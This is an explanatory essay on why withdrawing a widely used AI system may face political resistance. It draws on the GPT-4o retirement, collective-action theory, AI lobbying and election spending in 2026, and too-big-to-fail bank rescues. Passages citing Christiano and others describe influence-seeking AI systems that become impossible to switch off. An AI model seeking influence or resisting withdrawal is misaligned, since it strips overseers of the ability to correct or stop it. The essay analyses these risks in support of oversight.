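# Vested interests and too-big-to-fail politics in the withdrawal of AI systems

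## What does it mean to withdraw an AI system, and who would object?

Withdrawing an AI system means taking it out of use, temporarily or permanently, after people have begun to rely on it. The developer may choose to do this or a government may order it, and both happened in 2026. Most withdrawals are routine business decisions, made because a company has a newer model to sell. Emergency withdrawals are rarer and happen within hours or weeks, because someone with the power to act thinks the system poses a serious and immediate danger. For example, the system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

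Many AI products run on a handful of foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train and sell access to. A law firm's drafting tool, a bank's call centre and a teenager's chat companion may all run on the same model. Switching it off would therefore take a service away from many people at once, some of whom have money, votes or access to ministers. The fear is that their resistance would keep a dangerous system running, much as governments have rescued failing banks they judged too big to fail, meaning so large that their collapse would do intolerable damage.

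### Grades of withdrawal

The smallest withdrawal removes one version of one model. OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o, which many users loved for its warm manner, in August 2025. Users protested and the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed it from the ChatGPT app. The company gave two weeks' notice and said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of 'betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. *Kraj ChatGPT-a koji volimo*, in the Serbian tabloid Kurir, puts that 0.1% at about 800,000 people.

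Removing everything one developer offers would be a far bigger event, and outages give only a faint idea of its effects. On a Thursday in early September 2026, nearly 38,000 users in the United States reported trouble with ChatGPT to Downdetector, a site that tallies complaints about outages. Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme* reported that Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini also had problems that day. Complaints about these rivals were far fewer (around 1,400 each for Claude and Grok, 435 for Gemini), and the article gives no common cause. Still, a business that planned to switch suppliers in an emergency might have had trouble doing so that morning.

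A government can also withdraw AI from a particular use. If it barred AI from screening job applicants, every developer would have to stop offering its models for that task but could still offer them for others. The losers would mostly be the sellers and buyers of hiring software.

The broadest kind of withdrawal covers a whole class of systems, such as every model above some level of capability, whoever made it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an easier way to restrain AI, in which states ban new training runs above a set amount of computing power but let existing models keep running. This is politically attractive because it withdraws nothing, so customers keep the models they have. It works only while those models are safe enough to leave on. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a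 few to run, so once a dangerous one exists, the state has to police its use. Nobody can yet prove to an outsider that every copy of a model has been deleted, a problem Barnett calls unsolved. A withdrawn model will therefore usually still exist on a disk somewhere, and people who want it back can ask for that specific model to be restored.

The stakes also depend on how long the withdrawal lasts. A business that would only pay some overtime for a two-day pause may lose the product if the removal is permanent. Those who stand to lose have to persuade whoever decides, which may be a board, a minister or a court. Often the customer decides, and then there is hardly anyone to persuade. Сизов (2026), citing S&P Global Market Intelligence, reports in *Кладовище проектів штучного інтелекту поступово збільшується* that companies end up abandoning about 42% of their AI initiatives, for reasons such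 as weak demand or lack of money. Withdrawal is harder when a system works and makes money but looks dangerous.

Operators can also take milder steps than withdrawal. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists changing the standing instructions that steer the model, adding safeguards where other software connects to it, and putting another AI in charge of managing it. The paper reserves emergency shutdown for extreme cases. Opponents of a withdrawal can usually propose one of these milder steps instead, and sometimes it will be the better choice.

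### The firm, its assets and the running system

"Saving an AI company" can mean three things. A government might protect the firm, with its shareholders, staff and debts. It might protect the physical and financial assets, meaning the data centres, the chips and the loans that paid for them. Or it might protect the running system, the model that answers requests.

An AI company's failure and the withdrawal of its product can easily happen separately. The chatbot company Character.ai announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI had closed Atlas, its AI web browser, after less than a year and moved the most useful features into ChatGPT, but the company stayed in business. Сизов's survey of failed AI projects includes both cases. A state could likewise lend an AI developer enough to survive and, on the same day, order it to shut down its main model. Rescuing the firm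 is therefore weak evidence that the state would leave the model running, although a government that has lent money will want the borrower to have something to sell.

Data centre owners may not care much about any particular model, because if one is withdrawn they can rent the chips to somebody else. Barnett describes a much broader withdrawal, in which states that cannot trust the monitoring of chips power them down altogether as a last resort. That would end the income from every model on those machines, and could ruin a lender who would not have minded the withdrawal of a single model.

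### Needing a system and profiting from it

Resistance to withdrawing an AI system can come from technical dependence or from vested interests, which look alike from outside. Technical dependence means that nobody can do the task any other way, at least not soon. A vested interest means that somebody loses by the change because they have invested in the present arrangement or earn from it. A rough test is to imagine a perfect substitute arriving tomorrow, which would end objections based only on dependence but not those based on a vested interest.

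The opposition to withdrawing GPT-4o is close to a pure case of interest. OpenAI had a replacement in place, GPT-5.2, and most users had already moved to it. Yet a petition to keep the old model drew more than 20,000 signatures, some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors, Microsoft and SoftBank. According to National Herald, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the first shutdown attempt and found that more than a third treated the chatbot as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion. These users would deny that a substitute existed, and they have a point about companionship, but no essential task went undone. Kurir noted that other people had filed lawsuits alleging that the model did harm. The protest delayed the withdrawal by about six months and then failed. However, this was a dispute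 over a product, and OpenAI did not claim to face an emergency.

An organization can depend on an AI system even when nobody has a vested interest in keeping it. Suppose a public benefits office sorts claims with a model it runs on its own machines. The clerks who used to sort them have left. The managers dislike the system and want to replace it, and no supplier earns money from it, but if it stops this week, the claims won't get sorted. Now suppose the office instead rents the model from a contractor on a ten-year contract and counts the clerks' wages as savings in its budget. The office still can't do without the model, but now the contractor and the budget holder would object even to a good replacement.

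Dependence and financial interest call for different remedies. Preparation can reduce the problem of dependence, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed changeover procedures. These measures don't address the objections of investors, who have to be compensated or outvoted. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and the influence of AI companies as reversible. This is one author's judgement, without supporting data, but the order seems right because a legislature can curb lobbying faster than laid-off workers can be retrained.

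### The argument that the losers will resist

The threat is that companies and governments deploy an AI system widely because it is useful, and evidence then appears that it is misaligned. Engineers could still stop it, but those who would lose out if it were stopped resist, and it stays on. This threat depends on both the timing of the evidence and the engineers' ability to stop the system. Few people would have much to lose if the evidence appeared before wide deployment, and political resistance would matter little if engineers could no longer stop the system.

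An early version appears in *What failure looks like*, an essay that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) posted on the AI Alignment Forum. He argues that AI systems that seek influence gain it at first by being useful, including by making money for their owners. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Because the level of risk is hard to determine and reducing it may be expensive, people may not respond until there is a clear "warning shot", a failure bad enough to alarm those who survive it. Christiano adds that a society that is good at catching small failures may never have a medium-sized one to warn it.

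He was blunter in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said that once people have delegated most work to AI systems, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" will not want them to. He was referring largely to the AI systems themselves, as a vast new workforce. This differs from a claim about shareholders and mayors, and evidence for either claim does little to support the other.

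Human interests are more central to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people's labour, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces that labour, companies gain the money and the motive to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more AI, which brings them more money. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and culture. None of this requires a plot, since companies resist some regulation for the sake of future profits, states compete with other states, and some individuals defend their attachment to an AI companion. The scenario supports the claim about resistance well enough, but it does not require a sudden emergency or a single misaligned system, so it is less informative about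 whether a government facing either would act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to gradual scenarios of this kind and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) attribute the difficulty of withdrawing AI almost entirely to dependence. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to firms that accept it. Operations speed up until only more AI can keep pace, people lose the skills to take over again, and shutting AI off becomes increasingly disruptive. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a force without AI would be outmatched. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. The comparison works for a total shutdown, but grid operators do cut off single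 districts, and the passage does not address how far a narrower withdrawal would avoid the problem.

Barrett and colleagues come closest to describing the whole threat. They use a method from safety engineering that treats any hazardous operation as a control loop, in which a controller gives commands, the process responds, and sensors report back. They then look for ways the loop can fail. In one of their scenarios, the human controllers recognise that they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to, because they depend on it or because "powerful interests" want it to continue. The reasons may be economic (lost revenue), operational (a service that would stop), political (investors who resist limits on their returns) or psychological (officials who have staked their reputations on a project and cannot admit that it has gone wrong). The method lists possible failures but does not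 estimate how often they happen. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method applies to AI with general human-level ability, with no evidence yet.

All of this is argument, and none of these works measures how hard any group would fight a withdrawal or how often such fights succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same case about dependence, that people can be technically able to stop a system and still face strong pressure to keep it running, but they add that the outcome is not inevitable and decline to estimate a probability of extinction. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the literature on losing control of AI never defines control. The reasoning is plausible because it assumes that each actor will behave as similar actors often have. How strong the pressure is today depends on facts about particular groups.

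### The groups with something to lose

A constituency is a group with a shared stake in a policy and some means of defending it, which can be subtle. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools* that Google has been cutting off Search for schools that turn off its AI tools, and that over 540 of its staff signed a union petition asking it to stop. A school may not need the AI tools but still keep them because it needs Search. The petition also shows that a company's employees don't always side with its management.

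Timing matters because an emergency withdrawal may be over, or reversed, before the groups whose losses come later have organised. Nobody has measured these losses side by side, so the timings below are inferences from the kind of loss, and they assume a withdrawal wide enough to reach each group.

| Constituency | What it would lose | How soon | Means of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A tool, a habit, sometimes a companion | Minutes | Petitions, cancelled subscriptions, letters to investors |
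| Downstream businesses, whose products run on another company's model | Service to their own customers, then the customers | Hours | Contract claims, complaints to officials; switching supplier where they can |
| Employers that replaced staff | Output now, savings on wages later | Hours to days; months to rehire | Lobbying, delay in complying, warnings about essential services |
| AI developers | Revenue, reputation, their lead over rivals | Hours to days | Lobbying, technical knowledge officials lack, product terms that punish removal |
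| Investors and lenders | Share value, repayment of loans | Same day for share prices; months for loans | Pressure on boards, warnings of wider financial damage |
| National governments | Military and administrative capacity, later tax revenue | Hours for services; months for revenue | Refusing, delaying or narrowing the order |
| Localities with data centres | Local tax revenue and jobs, if the site goes idle | Months to years | Elected representatives, lawsuits |

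## Why do the few who would lose often beat the many who would gain?

The groups that would lose most from withdrawing an AI system are small compared with the public it would protect. Small groups like these often defeat much larger ones in politics, and economists and political scientists have argued about why since the 1960s. Their theories came from studying tariffs, farm policy and car safety, but the AI industry's political spending and the American elections of 2026 allow a rough test of them on AI.

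### Olson and the cost of joining in

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it. Groups mostly want things that benefit every member, including those who did nothing to help, such as a tariff or cleaner air. In a group of millions, one member's help makes almost no difference to the outcome, but it still takes money or time. A self-interested member therefore does nothing and hopes the others will act. The others reason the same way, so the group does little, even though everyone in it would be better off if everyone contributed.

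Small groups can secure a policy more easily because one member may gain enough to pay for the effort alone. If a policy is worth V to the whole group and costs C to obtain, a member who receives a fraction F of the benefit will pay the entire cost if F × V is greater than C. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $5 million lobbying campaign saves an industry $100 million. A company with 40% of the business saves $40 million and will pay the whole bill if it has to, and its smaller rivals benefit for free. If 100 million consumers share the same $100 million, each has one dollar at stake and none of them will fund the campaign.

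Large groups do organise when they can force members to pay, as some trade unions have, or when they offer something only members get, such as cheap insurance. Otherwise, Olson expected self-interested people to contribute nothing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom wrote that scholars came to call this the "zero contribution thesis". She won a Nobel prize for studying communities that successfully manage shared fisheries, forests and water, and their success shows that the thesis doesn't always hold. But people in such communities can usually watch one another, which the general public cannot do.

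Olson's logic works against any policy that hurts a few parties a lot and helps many people a little each. It also makes it hard for some of the losers to organise. Few of GPT-4o's remaining users seem to have signed the petition to save it, although signing takes a minute. A developer that earns most of its income from one model does not have this problem.

### Where AI withdrawal fits in Wilson's table

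In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many, and argued that each combination produces its own kind of politics. Concentrated losses with diffuse benefits are one of these combinations.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight it out | Entrepreneurial politics: the payers resist, and the policy needs a champion |
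| **Many people pay** | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually get their way with little public attention | Majoritarian politics: public opinion and the parties decide |

In the usual worry about AI, withdrawal belongs in the top right cell, because a developer, its investors and some dependent firms lose while everybody else becomes a little safer. That fits the withdrawal of one company's best model fairly well, except that rival developers would gain its customers, so there may be organised interests on both sides. If a whole class of models were withdrawn, hundreds of millions of users would lose something, so the losses would no longer be concentrated and the opponents might be a majority. As more people come to rely on AI, withdrawal moves down the table, towards the situation Christiano described, in which almost everyone objects. A government loan that keeps a failing developer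 in business belongs in the bottom left cell, since taxpayers each pay a little and a few firms gain a lot.

### When the winners don't know who they are

Olson's theory is about the effort and money that organising takes. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a majority can vote down a change that would benefit a majority even when organising takes neither and everyone votes rationally. They wrote about trade policy, but their reasoning applies to any reform whose winners are hard to identify beforehand.

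Imagine 100 people voting on a reform. Forty of them know they will gain 0.2 each, in whatever unit one likes. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2, but none of them knows which group they are in. The reform would leave 60 people better off and 40 worse off, and the total gain would be 60 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2 = 4. If everyone knew their own fate, it would pass by 60 votes to 40. But each of the uncertain 60 has one chance in three of gaining and two in three of losing, and so expects

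(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) ≈ −0.067.

All 60 vote against the reform, including the 20 who would have gained from it, and it fails by 60 votes to 40. Every voter knows the totals and cares only about their average outcome, so neither misinformation nor fear of risk explains the result.

Uncertainty can also get a bad reform passed. In a second example, scaled here to 100 people, ten know they will gain 0.3. Among the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but nobody knows who, so each expects to gain about 0.015 and everyone votes yes. Once the reform passes, the 70 losers discover that they have lost and can vote to repeal it. The good reform in the first example was never tried, so nobody learned who would have won, and the same people will reject it again next time. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this difference biases politics towards the status quo.

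Their historical evidence is suggestive but limited to a handful of cases. Authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment in the same journal, criticizes the argument, pointing out that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it, so reforms may last better than the original model implies.

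Both points apply to AI. A firm that would do well with another supplier may still oppose the withdrawal of its current model, because it can't know this until it tries. A trial withdrawal of a few days would give it evidence that argument can't. If a withdrawal lasted, firms would rehire staff or build on other systems, and some would come to defend the new arrangement. But while a model stays in use, people keep moving into work that depends on it, which adds to the opposition to withdrawing it.

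The example leaves out danger, which is the reason for an emergency withdrawal. Suppose each of the 60 also believed that leaving the system on carried a 1% chance of losing 10. Withdrawal would be worth an extra 0.1 to each, raising their expected gain from −0.067 to about +0.033, and the vote would be unanimous. So uncertainty about winners and losers matters most when people doubt the danger. It matters less when one official can act without a vote, although that official will still hear from people who reason this way.

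### People who never learn that they benefited

People saved from an accident by the withdrawal of an AI system don't see what they gained, because the accident didn't happen, whereas people who gain from a tariff cut eventually see lower prices. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, trying a reform reveals its winners, who can then defend it, but withdrawing a dangerous AI system reveals only the losers. The developer's revenue falls, a benefits office has a backlog, and no disaster follows, which is also what people would see if the system had been safe.

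The official who ordered the withdrawal can't point to anyone it saved. People who want the system back can cite each uneventful month as evidence that the order was a mistake, and the official can respond with little more than the original warning. Even beneficiaries generous enough to ignore Olson's logic can't organise, because they don't know who they are, and some may live abroad or not have been born yet.

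People an AI system has already harmed are better placed to push for its withdrawal than people it might harm later. They know they were hurt, they can find each other, and they can sue, as some people did over GPT-4o. A withdrawal that follows visible injuries can therefore draw on support that a purely preventive one lacks.

### When the many win

Diffuse interests win more often than all this suggests. Trumbull (2012) argues in *Strength in Numbers* that scholars influenced by Olson have misread how consumers fare against industry. He sees organisation as secondary to the harder task of persuading legislators that a group's aims are more legitimate than the industry's. Consumer groups do this by allying with regulators and some companies around a story about the wider public interest, such as protection from harm or better access to goods. Trumbull calls these alliances "legitimacy coalitions"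 and uses them to explain why industry has had less power than people think over farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States.

This is a good objection, and protection from harm is an obvious story for people who want a dangerous AI system switched off. But developers can tell a story too, that withdrawal takes a useful service from ordinary people. A coalition also takes time to build. It could help pass a law that lets a regulator order withdrawals, but it would be less useful in the week when the regulator has to use that power.

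Wilson's answer to Olson was the policy entrepreneur, a politician, journalist or campaigner who takes on the work of organising to win votes or fame, or because they believe in the cause. The standard example is Ralph Nader, whose attacks on unsafe cars preceded the American vehicle safety law of 1966. Alex Bores in New York, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado already play this role in AI. Each led work on a state AI law, and all three ran for Congress in 2026.

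Companies in the same industry can also disagree about regulation, because they compete and a rule that hurts one may suit another. AI developers, for example, disagree openly about it. Olson's formula leaves out these divisions because it treats an industry as a group with one aim.

### What the industry spent

American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying the federal government, but not how much they spend on each subject, so the largest firms' totals include a lot of lobbying unrelated to AI. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The next largest spenders among technology firms were Amazon ($17.89 million), Alphabet ($13.10 million) and Microsoft ($9.36 million). OpenAI spent just under $3 million, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.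 Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying that year at a record $130 million.

Lobbying spending rose again in 2026. Eleven large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41 million from January to June, 8% more than a year earlier, according to *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) by the campaign group Issue One. The group adds that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years before. Spending by those three has grown much faster than spending by the rest. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight, in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), counts about $7.5 million from them between July and September, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. The exact sum is uncertain, because the companies' own headline figures add up to only $5.79 million.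 Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These are small sums for an industry that is investing hundreds of billions of dollars, as one would expect from Olson's formula. Lobbying costs little compared with what a single large company has at stake, so the company can profit from lobbying on its own. The disclosures are weaker evidence about withdrawal. According to Infobae, Anthropic's filing covered online child safety, export controls and data centres' electricity costs, while OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests and safety oversight. Oversight could include a power to order withdrawals, but filings don't show which side a company took.

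Campaign money is easier to interpret. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, opposed each other over AI in 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) and HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) are the sources for the donors in the table below. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) is the source for the spending and results.

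| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Largest named donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife ($25 million); the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025) | Anthropic (half of the $80 million raised) |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
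| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Meta separately announced $65 million for committees working on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The table contradicts him, but it is consistent with Olson's argument because the public that wants stricter rules did not pay for the campaign. About $40 million of Public First's money came from one company with enough at stake to pay alone, and the group's other funders included Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei. A concentrated interest therefore backed the side that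 spoke for a diffuse one, much as Trumbull would expect. That support might not extend to an order to switch off Claude, since a company can favour rules that bind all its rivals and still fight one that removes its own product.

The money also bought less than the win rates suggest. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its advertisements were about issues such as immigration rather than AI, a method it took from the cryptocurrency industry. Bores lost his primary in June although his side outspent the other by almost two to one. His defeat mobilised supporters of regulation, and after protests from OpenAI's staff Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In Florida the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI regulation. Wiener and Rutinel won seats in the House.

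### The elections of 3 November 2026

Democrats took both the House and the Senate. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters, about 6 in 10 said AI will do more to hurt society than help it, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). Two-thirds said something similar in NBC's exit poll.

Far fewer people voted on AI. Only about a quarter of voters in the AP poll called it a "crucial" factor in their choice, while more than half said the same of government corruption and slightly fewer said it of the cost of living (Boston 25 News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). When the same poll asked for the single most important issue, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, which leaves at most 3 in 10 for all other issues combined (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). A month earlier, Pew Research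 Center had also found that the economy was the top issue (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

Data centres seem to have mattered more than AI in general. They were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). "Major" is weaker than "crucial", and some of this concern is probably about the cost of living again, because people blame data centres for their electricity bills. The issue also had to move votes between the parties to change the result. Most Republicans told CBS News they opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still predominantly voted Republican.

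The best evidence for a real effect comes from *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers for Talking Points Memo. Their August survey of 1,000 adults found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, and these opponents preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers conclude only that Republicans' ties to the industry "may have contributed" to their losses, which is more cautious than the headline. A single survey taken before the election can't show whether opposition to data centres came before support for the Democrats. Some voters may have turned against the Republicans over prices and then adopted the Democrats' view of data centres. AI may have contributed to the Democratic victory, but inflation, corruption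 and Donald Trump explain most of it.

Local ballots gave a clearer result. Voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Talking Points Memo, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Olson's problem is much smaller here, because voting takes little effort and a ballot measure covers one issue. In a congressional race, the same voter has to weigh AI against prices, corruption and a war. But these majorities are not a constituency for withdrawal, because blocking a new building takes nothing away from people who use AI. The Los Angeles Times cites a Pew finding that 62% of American adults say they interact with AI at least several times a week.

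The new Congress may be readier to regulate. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters more than the industry's money on this issue. Yet a bill still needs to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto, so an organised minority has several chances to stop it. These hurdles protect whatever arrangement is already in force. They would make it harder to pass a new law letting officials withdraw dangerous systems, but they would also make it harder for opponents to get Congress to reverse a withdrawal already ordered under existing powers. Those opponents would have to turn to the courts or to the officials themselves.

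## Why do governments rescue banks they had promised to let fail?

Bank regulators have faced this kind of pressure for decades, and they usually let banks fail anyway. More than 3,500 American banks have failed since 1933. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) typically takes over a failing bank on Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning, according to Zhang's *Too Scared to Use* (2026), a law professor's critique of American rules for failing banks. But governments have paid to rescue a few banks after saying they wouldn't.

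### What makes a bank too big to fail

Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that nearly failed in 1984, was the seventh-largest in the United States, with about $41 billion in assets, according to *Origins of Too Big to Fail Policy*. Its connections to other banks also mattered. At least 180 other banks stood to lose a lot if it failed, and it provided services to hundreds of banks, many of them in the Midwest, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. The banks that used its services would have struggled to find a substitute over a weekend. Kathleen Day, who has written a history of American financial crises, told Marketplace in *The history of too big to fail* (2023) that she prefers the phrase "too essential to fail".

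Banks also collapse fast, because they make loans that last for years and fund much of that lending with money borrowed for days. A depositor who thinks others are about to withdraw does best to withdraw first, so a rumour can ruin even a sound bank. Continental lost about 30% of its funding in ten days. Officials then have little time to check the bank's books or find a buyer.

A small bank's failure can do a lot of damage if other banks are exposed to it. Herstatt, only the 35th-largest bank in Germany, traded heavily in foreign currency. German regulators closed it partway through a working day in 1974, when it had received currency from other banks but had not yet paid for it. Zhang describes how banks around the world then held back payments to one another. Regulators might have prevented this by waiting to close Herstatt until the day's trades had settled.

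Many small banks can create the same problem as one large one. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks that can invest in the same industry or in different ones. If one fails, the other buys it and the government pays little. If both fail, no bank is left to buy them. Outside investors would manage the banks' loans badly, so the regulator may find it cheaper to rescue both. Bankers who foresee this have a reason to invest in the same industry as their rivals, which makes joint failures more likely.

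This incentive is strongest for small banks. A large bank can profit by surviving and buying a failed rival, but a small bank usually can't afford to buy a large one, so it is safer failing alongside other banks. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of American lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982, in which regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones. Bankers may also copy each other to protect their reputations, and Acharya and Yorulmazer leave open which motive matters more.

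### Why nobody believes the promise

A government could try to discourage risky banking by announcing that it will never rescue a bank. Few people would believe the announcement, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that when bankers and their lenders expect no rescue, they are careful, and a large bank has a 5% chance of failing. Its failure would cost the country 100, so the expected cost is

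0.05 × 100 = 5.

If they expect a rescue, they take more risk and the chance of failure rises to 15%. A rescue costs 40, so the expected cost is

0.15 × 40 = 6.

The government therefore does better by promising not to rescue anyone, provided people believe it. But if the bank fails anyway, the government loses 100 by keeping its promise and only 40 by breaking it, so it rescues the bank. Bankers and lenders can work this out in advance, so they ignore the promise, and the country is left with the 15% chance of failure.

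The result in this example depends on how much extra risk people take. If expecting a rescue raised the chance of failure only to 10%, the expected cost would be 4, and the government would do better to rescue banks openly. The two policies cost the same when the chance of failure is 12.5%.

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if it is best when announced but not when the time comes to carry it out. Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, find this problem even in a model where governments care only about the public's welfare. Such a government would do best to commit itself never to intervene, but it would not keep to that policy. The problem can therefore arise without lobbying, though lobbying can make it worse.

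The extra risk in the example is moral hazard, meaning greater risk-taking by people who expect others to bear the losses. Governments can reduce it by making a failed bank's owners pay, but Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that owners left with only a small share of the future profits have little reason to run the bank well. Punishing the owners also doesn't change the lenders' incentives. American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* explains that lenders who expect the government to repay them treat the bank as less risky than it is. The bank can then borrow cheaply to expand.

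### What happened in 1984, 2008 and 2023

The run on Continental began around 7 May 1984. Ten days later, the FDIC guaranteed all of its creditors, although only about 15% of the bank's debts were insured deposits. The FDIC later took 80% of the holding company. Shareholders lost their investment, managers lost their jobs, and the FDIC lost about $1.1 billion. The R Street Institute therefore describes the rescue as a bailout of the creditors. At a hearing that year, the official in charge of supervising national banks admitted he had no way to manage the failure of the largest. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail."

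In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, helped save the investment bank Bear Stearns. That September the government let a larger one, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt. The shock spread to money market funds, which investors had treated as safe as cash. The government did rescue AIG, an insurer with almost $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers. The support included $37.8 billion in cash and later $40 billion in capital. Congress first voted down a rescue fund for the whole financial system, then approved it a few days after the Dow Jones share index fell more than 7%. The fund paid out $443.5 billion and recovered most of it, leaving a final cost of $31.1 billion, according to Zhang.

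Silicon Valley Bank announced on Wednesday 8 March 2023 that it needed to raise money to cover losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw, and California's regulator closed the bank on Friday. By Sunday, federal officials had guaranteed all its deposits, more than 90% of which were above the insured limit. The guarantee cost the insurance fund about $20 billion. Rich investors had pressed for it in public. David Sacks, later President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, demanded on social media that officials protect every depositor before Monday. But runs had also started at other banks, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered.

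The panic spread to Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks. The Swiss authorities arranged for the other, UBS, to take it over. The central bank provided $108 billion in liquidity assistance, meaning loans to a bank that is short of cash, though Zhang calls it a transfer. The government also offered to cover $10 billion of losses. The authorities wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds, so some of its creditors did lose money.

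Lehman is the only one of these six firms whose creditors received little government protection, and the aftermath made later governments less willing to leave creditors exposed.

### How much of the subsidy remains

Lenders charge a bank less than its risk warrants if they expect the government to rescue it. The bank's saving is an implicit subsidy, which economists can estimate without waiting for a bank to fail. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) uses the market prices of six large American banks' debt, shares and share options to estimate how likely investors thought a rescue was. The estimated probability fell considerably after the 2008 crisis. For the same risk of insolvency, the banks then paid about 2.7 times as much to borrow from large investors as they had before the crisis.

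This is good evidence that lenders took the post-2008 reforms seriously. But the Australian National University, where Berndt and Zhu work, says the data end in 2022, so they don't show what lenders concluded from the rescues of 2023.

*Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, shows the too-big-to-fail subsidy falling in Europe and the United States but not in Asia. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, judged in 2021 that the reforms had made banks safer and easier to close. The economist Martin Hellwig disagreed with a draft of that evaluation in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, arguing that too big to fail "is still with us" and that the Board took too narrow a view of what shareholders' capital does.

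### Planning for a bank's death

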